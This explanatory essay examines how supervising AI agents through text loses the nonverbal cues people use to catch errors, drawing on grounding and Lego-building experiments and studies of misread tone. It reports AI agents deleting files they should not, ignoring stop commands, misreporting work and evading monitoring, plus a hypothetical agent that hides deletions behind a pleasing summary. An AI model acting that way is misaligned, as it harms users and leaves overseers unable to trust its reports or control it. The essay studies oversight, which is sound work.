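# Losing nonverbal correction when humans supervise AI through text

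## What is missing when people correct an AI in writing?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means instructing AI systems, judging what they produce, and correcting or stopping them when they go wrong. The person doing this, the overseer, works mostly through text, including typed requests, ratings, approval buttons and written records. People who supervise each other in the same room also have nonverbal cues, such as face, gaze, gesture, posture, tone and timing, which carry information that the words do not. Psychologists have studied since the 1960s how joint tasks change when partners lose some of the feedback they normally get from each other. A newer question is whether this loss also makes it harder to catch an AI's misunderstandings, errors and bad behaviour.

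### One folder, tidied twice

Ruth asks Owen, a colleague sitting next to her, to tidy the shared folder for their annual report. "Get rid of the old stuff," she says, meaning duplicates and stray screenshots. Owen thinks she also means eleven old drafts, two of which contain paragraphs she plans to reuse.

Owen and Ruth get several chances to catch the mistake. Owen may hesitate and glance at the folder, and Ruth, seeing the glance, adds that she means the duplicates. If that doesn't happen, Owen selects the drafts and pauses, and Ruth, who is looking at the same screen, says "not those". Or Owen asks "These can go?" and Ruth, half listening, gives a slow, flat "yes" that Owen hears as reluctance. If all of that fails, Ruth sees the first draft disappear, breathes in sharply and leans forward, and Owen lets go of the mouse before she speaks. Only one of the eleven drafts has been moved to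 the bin. Ruth could miss what happens on the screen, though, if she were reading her phone.

Now Ruth types the same request to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can open, move and delete files by itself. The agent also has to decide what "old stuff" means, and it chooses anything over a year old that nobody has marked as final. Owen hesitated and rested his pointer on the drafts, but the agent shows Ruth only a spinning icon and then a line about cleaning up outdated files. By the time the line appears, she has switched to her email. If the agent asks permission to delete eleven files, Ruth may have doubts, but her click on "Approve" is identical to a confident one. The deletions take less than a second. Ruth winces at the summary some minutes later, but the agent has already finished, and with no camera on her it could not have seen her reaction anyway.

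Real products work much like this. Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop*, a guide to the company's Cowork agent, tells users they can grant access to their files and "walk away". Progress updates appear during the work, a grey dot marks a session that needs attention, and the agent asks before deleting anything that "looks important". The user therefore hears about a deletion beforehand only if the agent judges that the file looks important.

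That judgement can fail. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organize his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* summarizes Davidov's account that the agent deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes the agent's message afterwards, which said its script had run a delete command on what it took for a separate, empty folder. Apple's support staff helped Davidov recover the pictures. A frown would have come too late, because the command ran at once and the agent had given no sign of doubt. People also lose time to react when they hand work to an agent. A human helper would have been slower, and might have dragged a folder labelled "photos" across a screen that somebody else could see.

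### Two directions

Information about a mistake can pass from the overseer to the AI or the other way. Ruth's flat "yes", sharp breath and lean are signals from the overseer, while Owen's hesitation and the resting pointer are signs of doubt from whoever is doing the work. Text conveys less of both, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, a camera on Ruth would not slow down an agent that never hesitates.

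For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported that, in half a million sessions, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found the discrepancy surprising. Part of it arises because Anthropic compared the agent's questions only with interruptions, which are rare in both datasets, while *SWE-chat* also counted corrections made after the agent had finished its turn, which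 were the majority.

An agent's question is also a poor substitute for Owen's hesitation, which is involuntary. The agent has to write that it is uncertain, and it won't do so when it is confidently wrong.

Some corrections fail for reasons other than missing cues, however. Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, reported in February 2026 that an agent called OpenClaw kept trying to delete emails from Yue's inbox despite repeated typed commands to stop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost an instruction to seek approval when it compacted its context, meaning it shortened its working record of the conversation. The typed commands were clear, and a sharper tone of voice would not have restored the lost instruction. Yue had to shut the agent down on the computer that hosted it.

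### Grounding, repair and backchannels

People in the same room need few words to catch a misunderstanding, and the standard account of why comes from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), they divided each contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which the speaker offers some words, and an acceptance, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood them. Grounding is the process by which the two establish together that something has been understood well enough for their purpose. How well it must be understood depends on that purpose. For example, a caller taking down a telephone number repeats the digits, while a friend hearing gossip needs only the gist.

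A listener may fail to notice the words, notice but mishear them, hear but misunderstand them, or understand them. Owen heard every word but got the meaning wrong, which is the hardest failure to spot because he doesn't notice anything missing. Speakers therefore look for positive evidence of understanding as well as complaints. The most basic kind is continued attention. Another is a fitting next turn, such as an answer that suits the question. A third is the backchannel, a brief response during someone else's turn, such as a nod or "mm-hm", by which the listener passes up the chance to object. An agent usually supplies the fitting next turn when it agrees to tidy the folder and starts looking through it. This shows that it has recognized the task, but not what it will count as old.

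Repair is how people fix problems of hearing or understanding. It begins with a trouble source, continues with an initiation, in which somebody flags the problem, and ends with a completion. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) found that listeners flag trouble and speakers fix it in all twelve languages they compared. Listeners can do this silently. When they want clarification, they may lean forward and stay there until they get it, according to *Visual bodily signals as core devices for coordinating minds in interaction*. In *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction*, Hömke, Levinson and colleagues (2025) had people answer questions from an animated character. When the character furrowed its brow as they spoke, their answers ran several seconds longer. Writing lacks these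 bodily signals, and written repair may also stall. In the discussion threads studied in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, participants often began repairs that nobody completed.

A frown may or may not be deliberate. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, separated signals from symptoms. A signal is an act that both people understand as one of them telling the other something, such as a head shake or "not those". A symptom is behaviour that nobody intends as a message but from which the other person still draws an inference, such as Ruth's wince. Hömke and colleagues tested how speakers respond to a frown, not whether the listener means anything by it, and the response may be all that matters for catching mistakes. The distinction matters more in text, where nearly everything Ruth types to an agent is a signal. The agent mostly receives what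 she has noticed, judged worth mentioning and put into words, though a few symptoms survive, such as a long delay or an irritated rephrasing.

### What each medium carries

Clark and Brennan described media by eight features that affect how people establish that they have understood each other. The table's entries for face-to-face talk and the telephone are theirs. They also described two people typing at linked terminals, the medium closest to chat, which had the same features as chat except that it allowed less private editing. The last column applies their definitions to agents like Cowork.

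| Feature | Meaning | Face to face | Telephone | Chat | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both share the same surroundings | Yes | No | No | Partly: both can open the files, but neither sees where the other is looking |
| Visibility | Each can see the other | Yes | No | No | No |
| Audibility | Each hears the other's timing and intonation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives roughly as the sender produces it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only while the overseer is watching |
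| Simultaneity | Both can send at once | Yes | Yes | No | Partly: the overseer can interrupt |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order, with nothing unrelated in between | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak: many actions separate one message from the next |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over messages | No | No | Yes | Yes, often at great length |
| Revisability | The sender can edit privately before sending | No | No | Yes | Yes for messages; a deletion may be final |

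Communicating with an agent left to work alone is more like emailing than chatting. Clark and Brennan noted that silence in email is ambiguous because the other person may not have received the message, may have read it without understanding it, or may have chosen not to reply. Ruth's silence during the tidying is just as ambiguous, but the agent keeps working anyway.

People also give instructions differently in writing. Clark and Brennan cite an experiment by the computer scientist Philip Cohen in which tutors taught students to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, tutors first made sure the student had found the right part, then explained what to do with it. At a keyboard, where each extra turn takes effort, they named the part and gave the instruction together. "Get rid of the old stuff" follows the keyboard pattern, because it tells the agent what to do with a set of files before the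 user and the agent have agreed which files those are.

Writing also has advantages. Ruth can reread her request before sending it, list the file types she wants to keep, and check the agent's summary against the folder a week later. Clark and Brennan report that people in working groups preferred to negotiate face to face but chose email for assigning tasks and reporting progress, which is much of what an overseer does. Clark and Krych point out that novelists and reporters make themselves understood without immediate feedback, although that takes training. In their own experiment, pairs building Lego models were much slower when the instructor could not see the builder's work.

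Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) describe similar advantages and drawbacks of text chat with AI in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. A carefully composed message that the reader can reread may prevent misunderstandings. But people tend to write only as much as they think necessary, and strict turn-taking can let a misunderstanding continue for several turns before anyone notices it. They also cite a 2016 study by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. If that is still true, some corrections are missing because the overseer does not bother to make them, regardless of what the medium allows.

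### How people supervise AI through text

Supervision begins before a system reaches its users. Human judgements enter at every stage of training, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, observe, from choosing data to auditing the finished system. In preference training, raters typically compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, and then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In a common version the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

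1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The rater contributes only a choice to this formula. A rater who picks A at once and one who grimaces at both answers before choosing A produce the same record, unless the form also asks how strong the preference was.

That makes the reward model a stand-in for what people want. It may fail to capture the intended objective, a problem that *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls misspecification. As outputs grow longer and harder to judge, raters may also reward behaviour that "looks good" without being good, a risk described in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). Richer reactions from raters would help with the first problem if the raters had sensed something that the form gave them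 no way to report, but they would not help with an answer that had fooled the raters completely.

Once a system is in use, overseers can type a correction or press thumbs up or thumbs down, though few give ratings. Agents also use approval requests, which hold up an action until the user agrees. Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, but users can switch that off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by the 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among new users to 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is more pessimistic and describes "approval fatigue", in which users confirm one prompt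 after another and stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Both accounts fit the figures, because the interruption rate doesn't measure whether users interrupted when it mattered.

Finally, there is the log, a written record of what an agent did that an overseer can read afterwards. It preserves far more detail than anyone would remember from watching Owen, but it is long, and the relevant facts are scattered across plans, commands and results that accumulate faster than people can review them. The overseer also cannot take the agent's commentary at face value. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

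### Three kinds of fault

Whether a missing frown matters depends on what has gone wrong. In a misunderstood instruction, the agent competently does something Ruth did not mean, deleting drafts because it counts them as old stuff. In a visible error, the agent understands the request but botches the job. Perhaps it deletes the final report, and Ruth finds a broken link. In misaligned behaviour, the agent pursues something its overseers did not want. Suppose training has rewarded it for tidy-looking folders and pleasing summaries. It deletes drafts that it has identified as still in use, then writes in its summary that it merged some duplicates. Ruth is delighted because the folder looks excellent.

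Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give some idea of how often the more noticeable faults occur. They analysed 16,118 episodes, from 20,574 programming sessions, in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit rule in 38% of the episodes, misread the developer's intention in 27%, misreported its own work in 23%, usually by announcing success too early, and written faulty code in 18%. These categories overlap. A typical misreading was a plausible guess at a vague request: a developer asked for pagination, wanting numbered pages, and got a page that scrolls forever. Tang and colleagues call all of these episodes "misalignment", a wider use of the word than the one here, and they count only problems that a developer noticed and complained about in writing. The count therefore omits users who silently undid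 the agent's work and users who were content with work that should have worried them.

Nonverbal cues help much more with some of the three kinds of fault than with others. A glance helps most with a misunderstanding, because it can expose the wrong reading before anyone acts on it. Ruth reacts to a visible error as soon as she looks at the result, so what matters is how soon she looks and whether her reaction reaches the agent. She has nothing to react to when misaligned behaviour looks acceptable, or when work that looks correct contains a silent defect, which may come from plain lack of skill. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that people find hard to judge, and a smile would indicate it no better than a click. Any warning would have to come from the AI's side or from someone who goes looking for faults.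 Baumann and colleagues report that the research group Transluce examined the SWE-chat sessions for misbehaviour and found severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of them and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%.

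## Do people make fewer mistakes together when they can see each other?

People who can talk can often catch a misunderstanding without seeing anything, so a glance or a frown may not add much. Psychologists have mostly tested this with tasks in which one person knows what the finished work should look like and a partner has to produce it, while the experimenters limit what the two can see or hear of each other. Clark and Krych's Lego experiment is especially useful because they hid the partners' faces and the work separately, and removed the conversation for some pairs.

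### Ten Lego models

Clark and Krych recruited 76 Stanford students and paired them with strangers. In each pair, the director had a finished model that the builder could not see, and the builder had dozens of loose blocks. Each model had six to eight large blocks and did not look like anything with a name, such as a bridge or an animal.

In each of twenty-eight pairs, a director and a builder sat at opposite ends of a two-metre table and talked freely while building ten models. For half of these pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks and hands from the director, though the two could still see each other's faces. On five of the ten models, every pair also had a higher barrier that blocked the view of faces but not of the blocks. Another ten pairs never talked. Their directors recorded instructions for all ten models, and the builders worked from the recordings about a week later, pausing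 and rewinding at will.

Pairs worked much faster when the director could see the blocks, averaging 90 seconds per model instead of 194, and they used fewer than half as many words. Seeing each other's faces saved about eight seconds, too little to distinguish from chance, and made no difference on any other measure.

The partners did look at each other's faces when they could. In one exchange, a builder named Ken put down a block, heard nothing for 1.4 seconds, and looked up at Jane, the director. She shook her head only after he looked up. With a barrier between them, she could presumably have said "no" just as quickly. Seeing faces may have added so little because both partners could speak and were listening to each other.

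The talking pairs got only 12 of 280 models wrong, each by a single block. Five of these errors occurred when the work was visible and seven when it was hidden. Pairs had no time limit, so they could keep checking when unsure, and they took longer when the work was hidden. With so few errors, the experiment was unlikely to reveal a difference in accuracy between these conditions.

Builders who worked from recorded instructions got 39% of the models wrong, compared with 5% for the comparable live pairs, who could talk but whose directors could not see the blocks. The most accurate recorded pairs did only as well as the least accurate of those live pairs. Builders could rewind the tape, but that didn't make up for being unable to ask questions. They also spent longer on each model than live pairs needed to describe and build it together.

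Most of the errors seem to have come from the instructions. One director's recording led the builder to get all ten models wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave the same recording to a second builder, he got nine wrong. Directors could study each model for as long as they wanted before speaking, but their instructions still had gaps that a live partner would have exposed. The experimenter also showed the live pairs any errors after each model, whereas the recorded directors never learned how their instructions had turned out and so had no chance to improve. This may explain part of the difference between 5% and 39%.

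### A block held in the air

Live pairs worked faster when the director could see the work, partly because they spent less time checking. For one of the ten models, Clark and Krych timed how long the partners kept discussing a block after it was in the right place. This took 21% of the total time when the director could not see the work and 5% when the director could. Builders whose director could not see would describe where the block was and wait for a "yeah". When the director could see the block, the builder did not have to say anything before the director went on to the next instruction.

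Seeing the work also let directors change their instructions mid-sentence. Jane was partway through "and put it on the right hand half of the" when Ken held a block over the correct spot. Within about a third of a second she broke off to say "yes", then finished her sentence with "of the green rectangle". Ken attached the block. If Jane had finished the sentence first, Ken might have taken the delay to mean he had the wrong place. In another pair, the builder held a block over four places in about four seconds, and the director rejected the first three and accepted the last.

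Before placing a block, builders often held it over the spot where they thought it should go. Clark and Krych call this poising, and it was the builders' most common hand gesture in the recordings they analysed. It shows the director the builder's guess while the guess is still easy to change. An approval request from an AI agent also shows a guess, but a single request may cover changes to eleven files.

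Builders also showed when they did not have a guess. They held a block still, or kept it high above the model, and in all 29 of these cases the director supplied more information. This is the closest the experiment comes to Owen hesitating over the old drafts, although Owen's hesitation wasn't meant to communicate anything. Most of the builders' gestures seem to have been meant for the director, since builders stopped making them when the barrier hid their hands.

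Directors gave more weight to what builders did than to what they said. One director, Helen, asked for a green piece, and her partner Molly said "m-hm" without reaching for it. Helen described the piece again, and Molly nodded and said "m-hm" again but still didn't reach for it. Molly had apparently understood the first time, and she picked the piece up a few seconds later. Helen didn't need to repeat herself, but her caution was reasonable, since people also say "m-hm" to instructions they have misunderstood.

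### Late, partial and missing views

The Lego pairs had either a full view of the work or none. People overseeing AI agents usually have something in between, such as occasional updates or a view of one file at a time. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, moved a similar task onto computer screens to vary the view more finely. A helper told a worker how to arrange four coloured pieces into a pattern that only the helper could see. The two could talk but could not see each other. *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) reports three more experiments of this kind. The table gives the average time per puzzle.

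| Experiment | Helper's view of the worker's puzzle | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gergle and colleagues, 2004 (12 pairs) | Live | 52 |
| | Three seconds late | 70 |
| | None | 77 |
| Gergle and colleagues, 2013, delay (12 pairs) | Live | 51 |
| | Three seconds late | 69 |
| | None | 75 |
| Gergle and colleagues, 2013, snapshots (32 pairs) | Live | 50 |
| | Still pictures, sent when the worker chose | 73 |
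| Gergle and colleagues, 2013, partial view (24 pairs) | Whole work area | 55 |
| | Area of four pieces | 59 |
| | Area of one piece | 68 |
| | None | 92 |

A three-second delay removed most of the benefit of seeing the work. By the time the helper saw a piece move, the conversation had moved on. In separate work, the researchers found that communication began to break down when the delay exceeded about one second. The snapshots, which resemble an agent's progress updates, were also a poor substitute for a live view. A worker who has misunderstood an instruction has no particular reason to send a picture at that moment.

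By contrast, a small view, showing an area the size of a single piece, cut the average time by about a quarter, and enlarging it brought smaller gains. Gergle and colleagues think the helper used the view both for grounding, by seeing which piece the worker had picked up and so whether the description had worked, and for tracking progress on the puzzle. When the view was small, pairs talked more about progress, with remarks such as "ok, done", but they described positions much as before.

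Seeing the work helped more when the task was harder to describe in words. In the 2013 delay experiment, some pairs had plain-coloured pieces and others had tartan ones, which are hard to describe. Tartan pieces took much longer than plain ones when the helper could not see the work, but a live view almost eliminated the difference. In the 2004 experiment, a view helped most when the pieces kept changing colour. The researchers concluded that talking may be enough for simple, stable objects with obvious names. By the same reasoning, seeing the work matters less for an instruction to delete every file ending in ".tmp" than for one to "get rid of the old stuff".

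Gergle and colleagues also explain why seeing someone act is better than hearing that they have understood. Suppose the helper says to put a piece "kitty-corner" to another, meaning diagonally, and the worker places it directly above. Thinking this is correct, the worker will report that it is done. A helper who is watching can see that the worker understood the phrase differently and can use a plainer one.

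As in the Lego experiment, pairs solved nearly all the puzzles correctly, so these results are mainly about speed. More realistic tasks have given less consistent results. The 2004 paper describes an earlier study by some of the same researchers in which people repaired a bicycle with help from an expert. They were much faster with the expert beside them than with a voice link alone, but adding video from a head-mounted camera, which slipped and gave a poor view, did not speed them up. The paper also describes a 2003 study, one of the few comparisons that include text, in which pairs who had video of the workspace did better than pairs who had only audio or text.

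### Typing instead of talking

A live partner who can only type might fall anywhere between the talking pairs and the recorded ones. *Communicative Effectiveness of Written versus Spoken Feedback* (Fox Tree and Clark, 2013) came close to testing this. Over a video link, a director described twelve abstract shapes, and a partner tried to put matching cards in the right order within five minutes. The director always spoke, while some partners replied aloud and others typed. In every pair, the two people could see each other's faces.

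Partners who could talk placed an average of 9.2 cards correctly, and those who typed placed 4.0. Seeing a partner's face evidently did not make up for the loss of speech. These pairs ran into a time limit, so slower communication meant fewer correct cards, whereas the Lego pairs could take twice as long and still get the model right.

The typists asked for more information about as often as the talkers did, but they were much less likely to add something of their own. Talkers often asked the director to confirm a detail, such as whether one leg was thicker than the other, or suggested a new way of seeing the shape, such as a waving man who might also be a watering can. They suggested a new description almost three times per session on average, while the typists in one-to-one sessions never did. Suggestions like these help because the director can compare them with the intended shape, whereas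 a question like "What do the arms look like?" shows only that the partner is unsure.

This evidence is thin, with five pairs in each condition, and it can't separate the effect of losing tone from the effect of typing slowly. An AI agent writes far faster than a student, so slow typing mainly holds back the overseer, who may let a doubtful assumption pass because explaining the problem would take three sentences.

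With two or three partners per director, typing and talking gave similar results. Fox Tree and Clark suggest that text helps groups because several people can reply at once and their messages stay on the screen. On average, typing groups did slightly better as they grew, but the gap between typing and talking closed mostly because talking groups did much worse than talking pairs. The comparison between pairs is more relevant to one person overseeing one agent.

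### When a listener's face matters

In the 1980s, the organization researchers Richard Daft and Robert Lengel proposed media richness theory, which predicts that seeing faces would matter more than it did in the Lego experiment. The theory ranks media by how quickly people can reply, how many kinds of cue the medium carries, how personal it is and how varied its language can be. Face-to-face talk ranks highest, followed by the telephone and then written documents. According to the theory, people need a rich medium when a situation is open to several interpretations, but a memo is enough for routine facts.

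Gergle and colleagues cite Daft and Lengel among the early researchers who thought people had to see each other's faces to coordinate well, and report that many studies failed to support this. One of the two reviews they cite appeared in 1977, before Daft and Lengel's theory, so the failures are evidence against the importance of faces more than against the theory as a whole. The theory also puts quick replies, voices and faces on a single scale. The Lego experiment suggests that these should be treated separately, because hiding faces made almost no difference, while preventing replies led to many errors.

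The tartan puzzles fit part of the theory, because extra information helped most where words were least adequate. But the useful information was a view of the pieces, while Daft and Lengel were thinking of situations in which people don't yet agree on what the problem is. A Lego director never faces that. Fox Tree and Clark mention a 1993 study of group decisions, a task closer to the theory, in which people reached more agreement face to face than by text. Text removed both voices and faces, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

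Better evidence that faces matter comes from storytelling. In *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) asked people to tell a stranger about a close call they had had. They distinguished listeners' generic responses, such as a nod or "mm-hm", which would suit almost any story, from specific ones, such as a wince or a gasp, which fit a particular moment in it. In the first of two experiments, some listeners had to work out how many days were left until Christmas while the other person talked. These listeners gave fewer than a tenth as many specific responses as attentive listeners did, and independent raters judged that their narrators told their stories less well, although the plots were just as promising.

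Those narrators knew that their listeners had another task, so they may have tried less hard. In the second experiment, the researchers briefed listeners in private and had them count words beginning with "t". This made them watch the narrator and listen closely while ignoring the story. They still nodded, though somewhat less than usual, but almost never winced or exclaimed. The narrators told the endings of their stories less well. One man described a falling tree that clipped his foot as he ran, and got a slight nod and a smile. He then rambled, pointed out that he and his partner had been running for their lives, and half apologized for the story.

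Bavelas and colleagues think the missing winces partly explain why the stories were worse, but they say they can't show this statistically, because an unresponsive listener makes for a worse story and a worse story gives the listener less to react to. They also took away the listener's attention while leaving the face in full view, and some of the missing reactions were sounds or words. The experiments therefore show that people speak better to someone who is following them, but not that the speaker has to see that person.

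Listeners' nods may matter most when a speaker is struggling. In *How listeners respond to speaker's troubles* (Healey, Lavelle and colleagues, 2013), 54 people in groups of three debated who should jump from a sinking hot-air balloon while cameras tracked their head movements. Listeners' nods followed the speaker's hesitations and restarts more closely than the speaker's rate of speech. Even the person the speaker wasn't facing tended to respond, usually one to three seconds later. Healey and colleagues infer that listeners use this feedback mainly to help speakers recover, but they didn't measure whether the nods helped. A typed request hides this kind of trouble from an AI, because the writer deletes false starts before sending it and the AI can't see where the writer hesitated.

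The experiment by Hömke and colleagues, in which an animated character frowned, comes closest to isolating the effect of the face, but the researchers did not test whether anyone understood the longer answers better. The evidence that seeing a face helps is strongest when one person is explaining or telling something at length and needs to know how the other is reacting. It is weak for tasks in which both people are looking at an object and can talk. None of these experiments shows that seeing a partner's face reduces mistakes.

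### From a Lego director to an AI overseer

Someone who supervises an AI through text loses several things, and the experiments suggest that some matter more than others. For a task like tidying a folder, Ruth probably loses little by not seeing a face, and the agent doesn't have one anyway. Whether the agent would benefit from seeing her face is a separate question. She loses more by not seeing the work as it happens, but that is due more to how people use agents than to text itself. She could type instructions and still watch the files on a screen if the agent showed them and worked slowly enough for her to follow.

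Losing all live response seems to do the most harm, because errors rose sharply when directors had none. A user who writes one request and walks away is in much the same position as a director speaking into a tape recorder. The recorded directors did not know which parts of their instructions were unclear, and Ruth doesn't know that "old stuff" is unclear. Unlike the directors, she can revise her request before sending it, and the agent can ask her a question.

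The comparison shouldn't go much further, because the Lego experiment had no text condition. Even the pairs who could see neither faces nor blocks could hear each other, so they still had tone of voice, quick interruptions and meaningful pauses. This means 194 seconds is not an estimate of how long typing pairs would have taken. The 39% error rate can't be used as an estimate for chat either, because people in a chat do answer each other.

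These experiments also made mistakes unusually easy to recognize. The director had the finished model on the table and could compare it with the builder's work at a glance, and both partners wanted the two to match. Without that model, the director could have watched the builder put a block in the wrong place and approved it. Ruth can recognize mistakes with her own drafts because she knows which ones she needs, but someone overseeing an agent that writes software or analyses data often has no finished version to compare with its work.

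## Can writers tell when their tone has been misread?

The Lego directors in live pairs could always tell a doubtful "okay" from a confident one by its sound. A typed "okay" looks the same either way. Writers can make up for this by putting their doubts into words, but they will do so only if they realize that the reader can't hear their tone. Psychologists have mostly used sarcasm to test whether writers realize this. A sarcastic remark means roughly the opposite of its literal words, so misreadings are easy to count.

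### Sarcasm by e-mail

In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) gave 30 pairs of students statements about everyday subjects such as campus food. One student in each pair conveyed the statements by e-mail or by voice, some seriously and some sarcastically, and predicted how often the partner would get the tone right. The partner then judged whether each statement was serious or sarcastic, so guessing would have been right half the time.

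Senders expected their partners to identify the tone of their statements correctly about 78% of the time, whether the partners heard the statements or read them. Partners who heard them were right 73% of the time, close to the senders' prediction. Partners who read them were right 56% of the time, which is near chance and well below the prediction.

The statements came with little context, which probably made the task harder than reading real e-mail. Two people who both know that the canteen is awful don't need a tone of voice to understand that "I love the canteen" is sarcastic. But according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, Kruger and colleagues found that misunderstandings were common even when sender and recipient knew each other.

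Riordan and Trichtinger (2016), in *Overconfidence at the Keyboard*, nearly replicated the result with a wider range of emotions. In three experiments, both writers and readers of e-mails were more confident than their accuracy justified. Medical Xpress' *Friends are no better than strangers in accurately identifying emotion* (2016) reports that friends read each other's emotions no better than strangers did, and quotes a researcher as saying that readers could tell a writer was angry but not how angry. This matters for oversight because an overseer's doubts usually vary in strength.

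*You're Joking*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2006 study by Adam Galinsky and colleagues in which people with power were worse at predicting how others would take sarcasm. The finding may apply to overseers, who by definition have authority over an agent, but the study was about power over other people.

### Hearing your own voice

Kruger and colleagues suspected that senders "hear" the intended tone as they write and forget that it isn't on the page. In their fourth experiment, senders read their messages aloud, either in the tone they intended or in the opposite one, for example reading a sarcastic line as if they meant it. The first group was as overconfident as senders in the earlier experiments, but in the second group the overconfidence disappeared. General optimism about their writing should not have depended on the tone in which they read it. In a fifth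 experiment, senders who had watched a performance of jokes expected readers to find the typed versions funnier.

People who know what a message is supposed to mean can misjudge how someone else will take it, even when they can hear the speaker's voice. In Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues' *Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021), 142 students read stories about Tom and listened to the voicemails he left for friends. In one story, Tom sits through a dull dance class, then tells his friend Eileen that he can't think of a better way to spend his Tuesday evenings. Eileen knows nothing about the class, so she has no reason to suspect sarcasm. The students rated how each friend would take the message, from 1 for definitely sincere to 7 for definitely sarcastic. Without feedback, their ratings averaged 3.75 when they knew Tom was being sarcastic and 3.11 when they knew he was sincere, although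 his friends were equally uninformed in both cases.

Damen and colleagues also tried two kinds of feedback. Telling students how wrong they were brought the ratings down to 1.79 and 1.37, so they improved but were still somewhat influenced by what they knew. Other students read what the friend did next (Eileen, for example, planned to look for her dancing shoes), and their ratings averaged 1.43 in both cases. People get this second kind of feedback all the time in conversation, because a listener who has missed the sarcasm usually says or does something that shows it, but an e-mail writer may never see how the reader reacted.

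### What readers put in the gap

Readers supply the tone that text leaves out. In *When what you type isn't what they read*, Epley and Kruger (2004) gave students false information about a stranger, then had them interview that person by telephone or e-mail. Some interviewers saw a photograph of a smartly dressed student and were told the student had excellent grades in physics and philosophy. Others saw a student in a torn Metallica T-shirt and were told the student studied hotel administration, had poor grades and was proudest of an achievement in football. The researchers transcribed the telephone answers and sent them to the e-mail interviewers, so both the telephone and e-mail groups received the same words.

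The false information still affected how intelligent the interviewee seemed after the e-mail interviews, but made no reliable difference after the telephone interviews. Each medium had only 19 interviewers, but two more experiments, with 60 and 84 students, produced the same pattern for how outgoing the interviewee seemed. In the second of these, independent raters scored the ambiguity of the answers at an average of 5.9 out of 10 in writing and 3.9 as speech. That difference statistically accounted for the effect of the medium. The pattern also held in a follow-up in which the e-mail interviewees typed their own answers.

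An AI agent reading a typed approval may have a similar problem, if language models fill gaps the way people do. It has asked for permission and is looking for an answer, so it will probably take a sentence containing "go ahead" as plain consent.

The experiments give less support to the idea that Ruth will read an agent's vague summary as good news because she expects the agent to be competent. In all three, the medium made a clear difference only when the expectation was unflattering, such as that the interviewee was unintelligent or shy. Epley and Kruger suspect that speaking aloud makes people come across as more outgoing and somewhat brighter.

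### Voice without a face

If text loses something important, it would help to know whether the loss comes from the missing face or the missing voice. In *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, Kraus (2017) ran five experiments in which 1,772 people estimated what someone else was feeling, and compared their estimates with that person's own report. In one experiment, strangers talked in a lit room and a dark one. In another, they talked on calls with and without video. In the other three, people recruited online watched or listened to recordings.

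In every experiment, people who could only hear were slightly more accurate than people who could hear and see. On the calls, for instance, estimates were off by an average of 1.10 points per emotion without video and 1.24 with it. Kraus thinks faces distract people from the voice, and callers did report paying less attention to pitch, speed and volume when they had video.

The advantage is not robust, however. On the calls, it appeared only among people who had the video call first. On a second measure of accuracy that Kraus reports, voice alone was not significantly better in three of the five experiments. Of three earlier studies by other researchers, two found no difference and one found that people did better with both face and voice. A reanalysis published in 2018, *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions*, concluded that the advantage was too small to matter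 in practice.

In Kraus's fifth experiment, 406 participants judged the emotions of friends teasing each other. This experiment is more relevant to text because one group heard the transcript read by a monotonous synthetic voice instead of a human one.

| What participants received | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| The friends' voices | 2.41 |
| Voices and video | 2.54 |
| Silent video | 2.73 |
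| Synthetic voice reading the words | 2.97 |

The gap between the human and synthetic voices is four times as large as the disputed gap between voice alone and voice with video. People did worse when the flat synthetic voice read the words than when they had no words at all. They might have done better with a transcript, since a monotone can make a friendly insult sound cold, while a reader can imagine a suitable tone. But Kraus cites a 2007 study by Judith Hall and Marianne Schmid Mast in which people who heard the speakers were more accurate than people who read a transcript.

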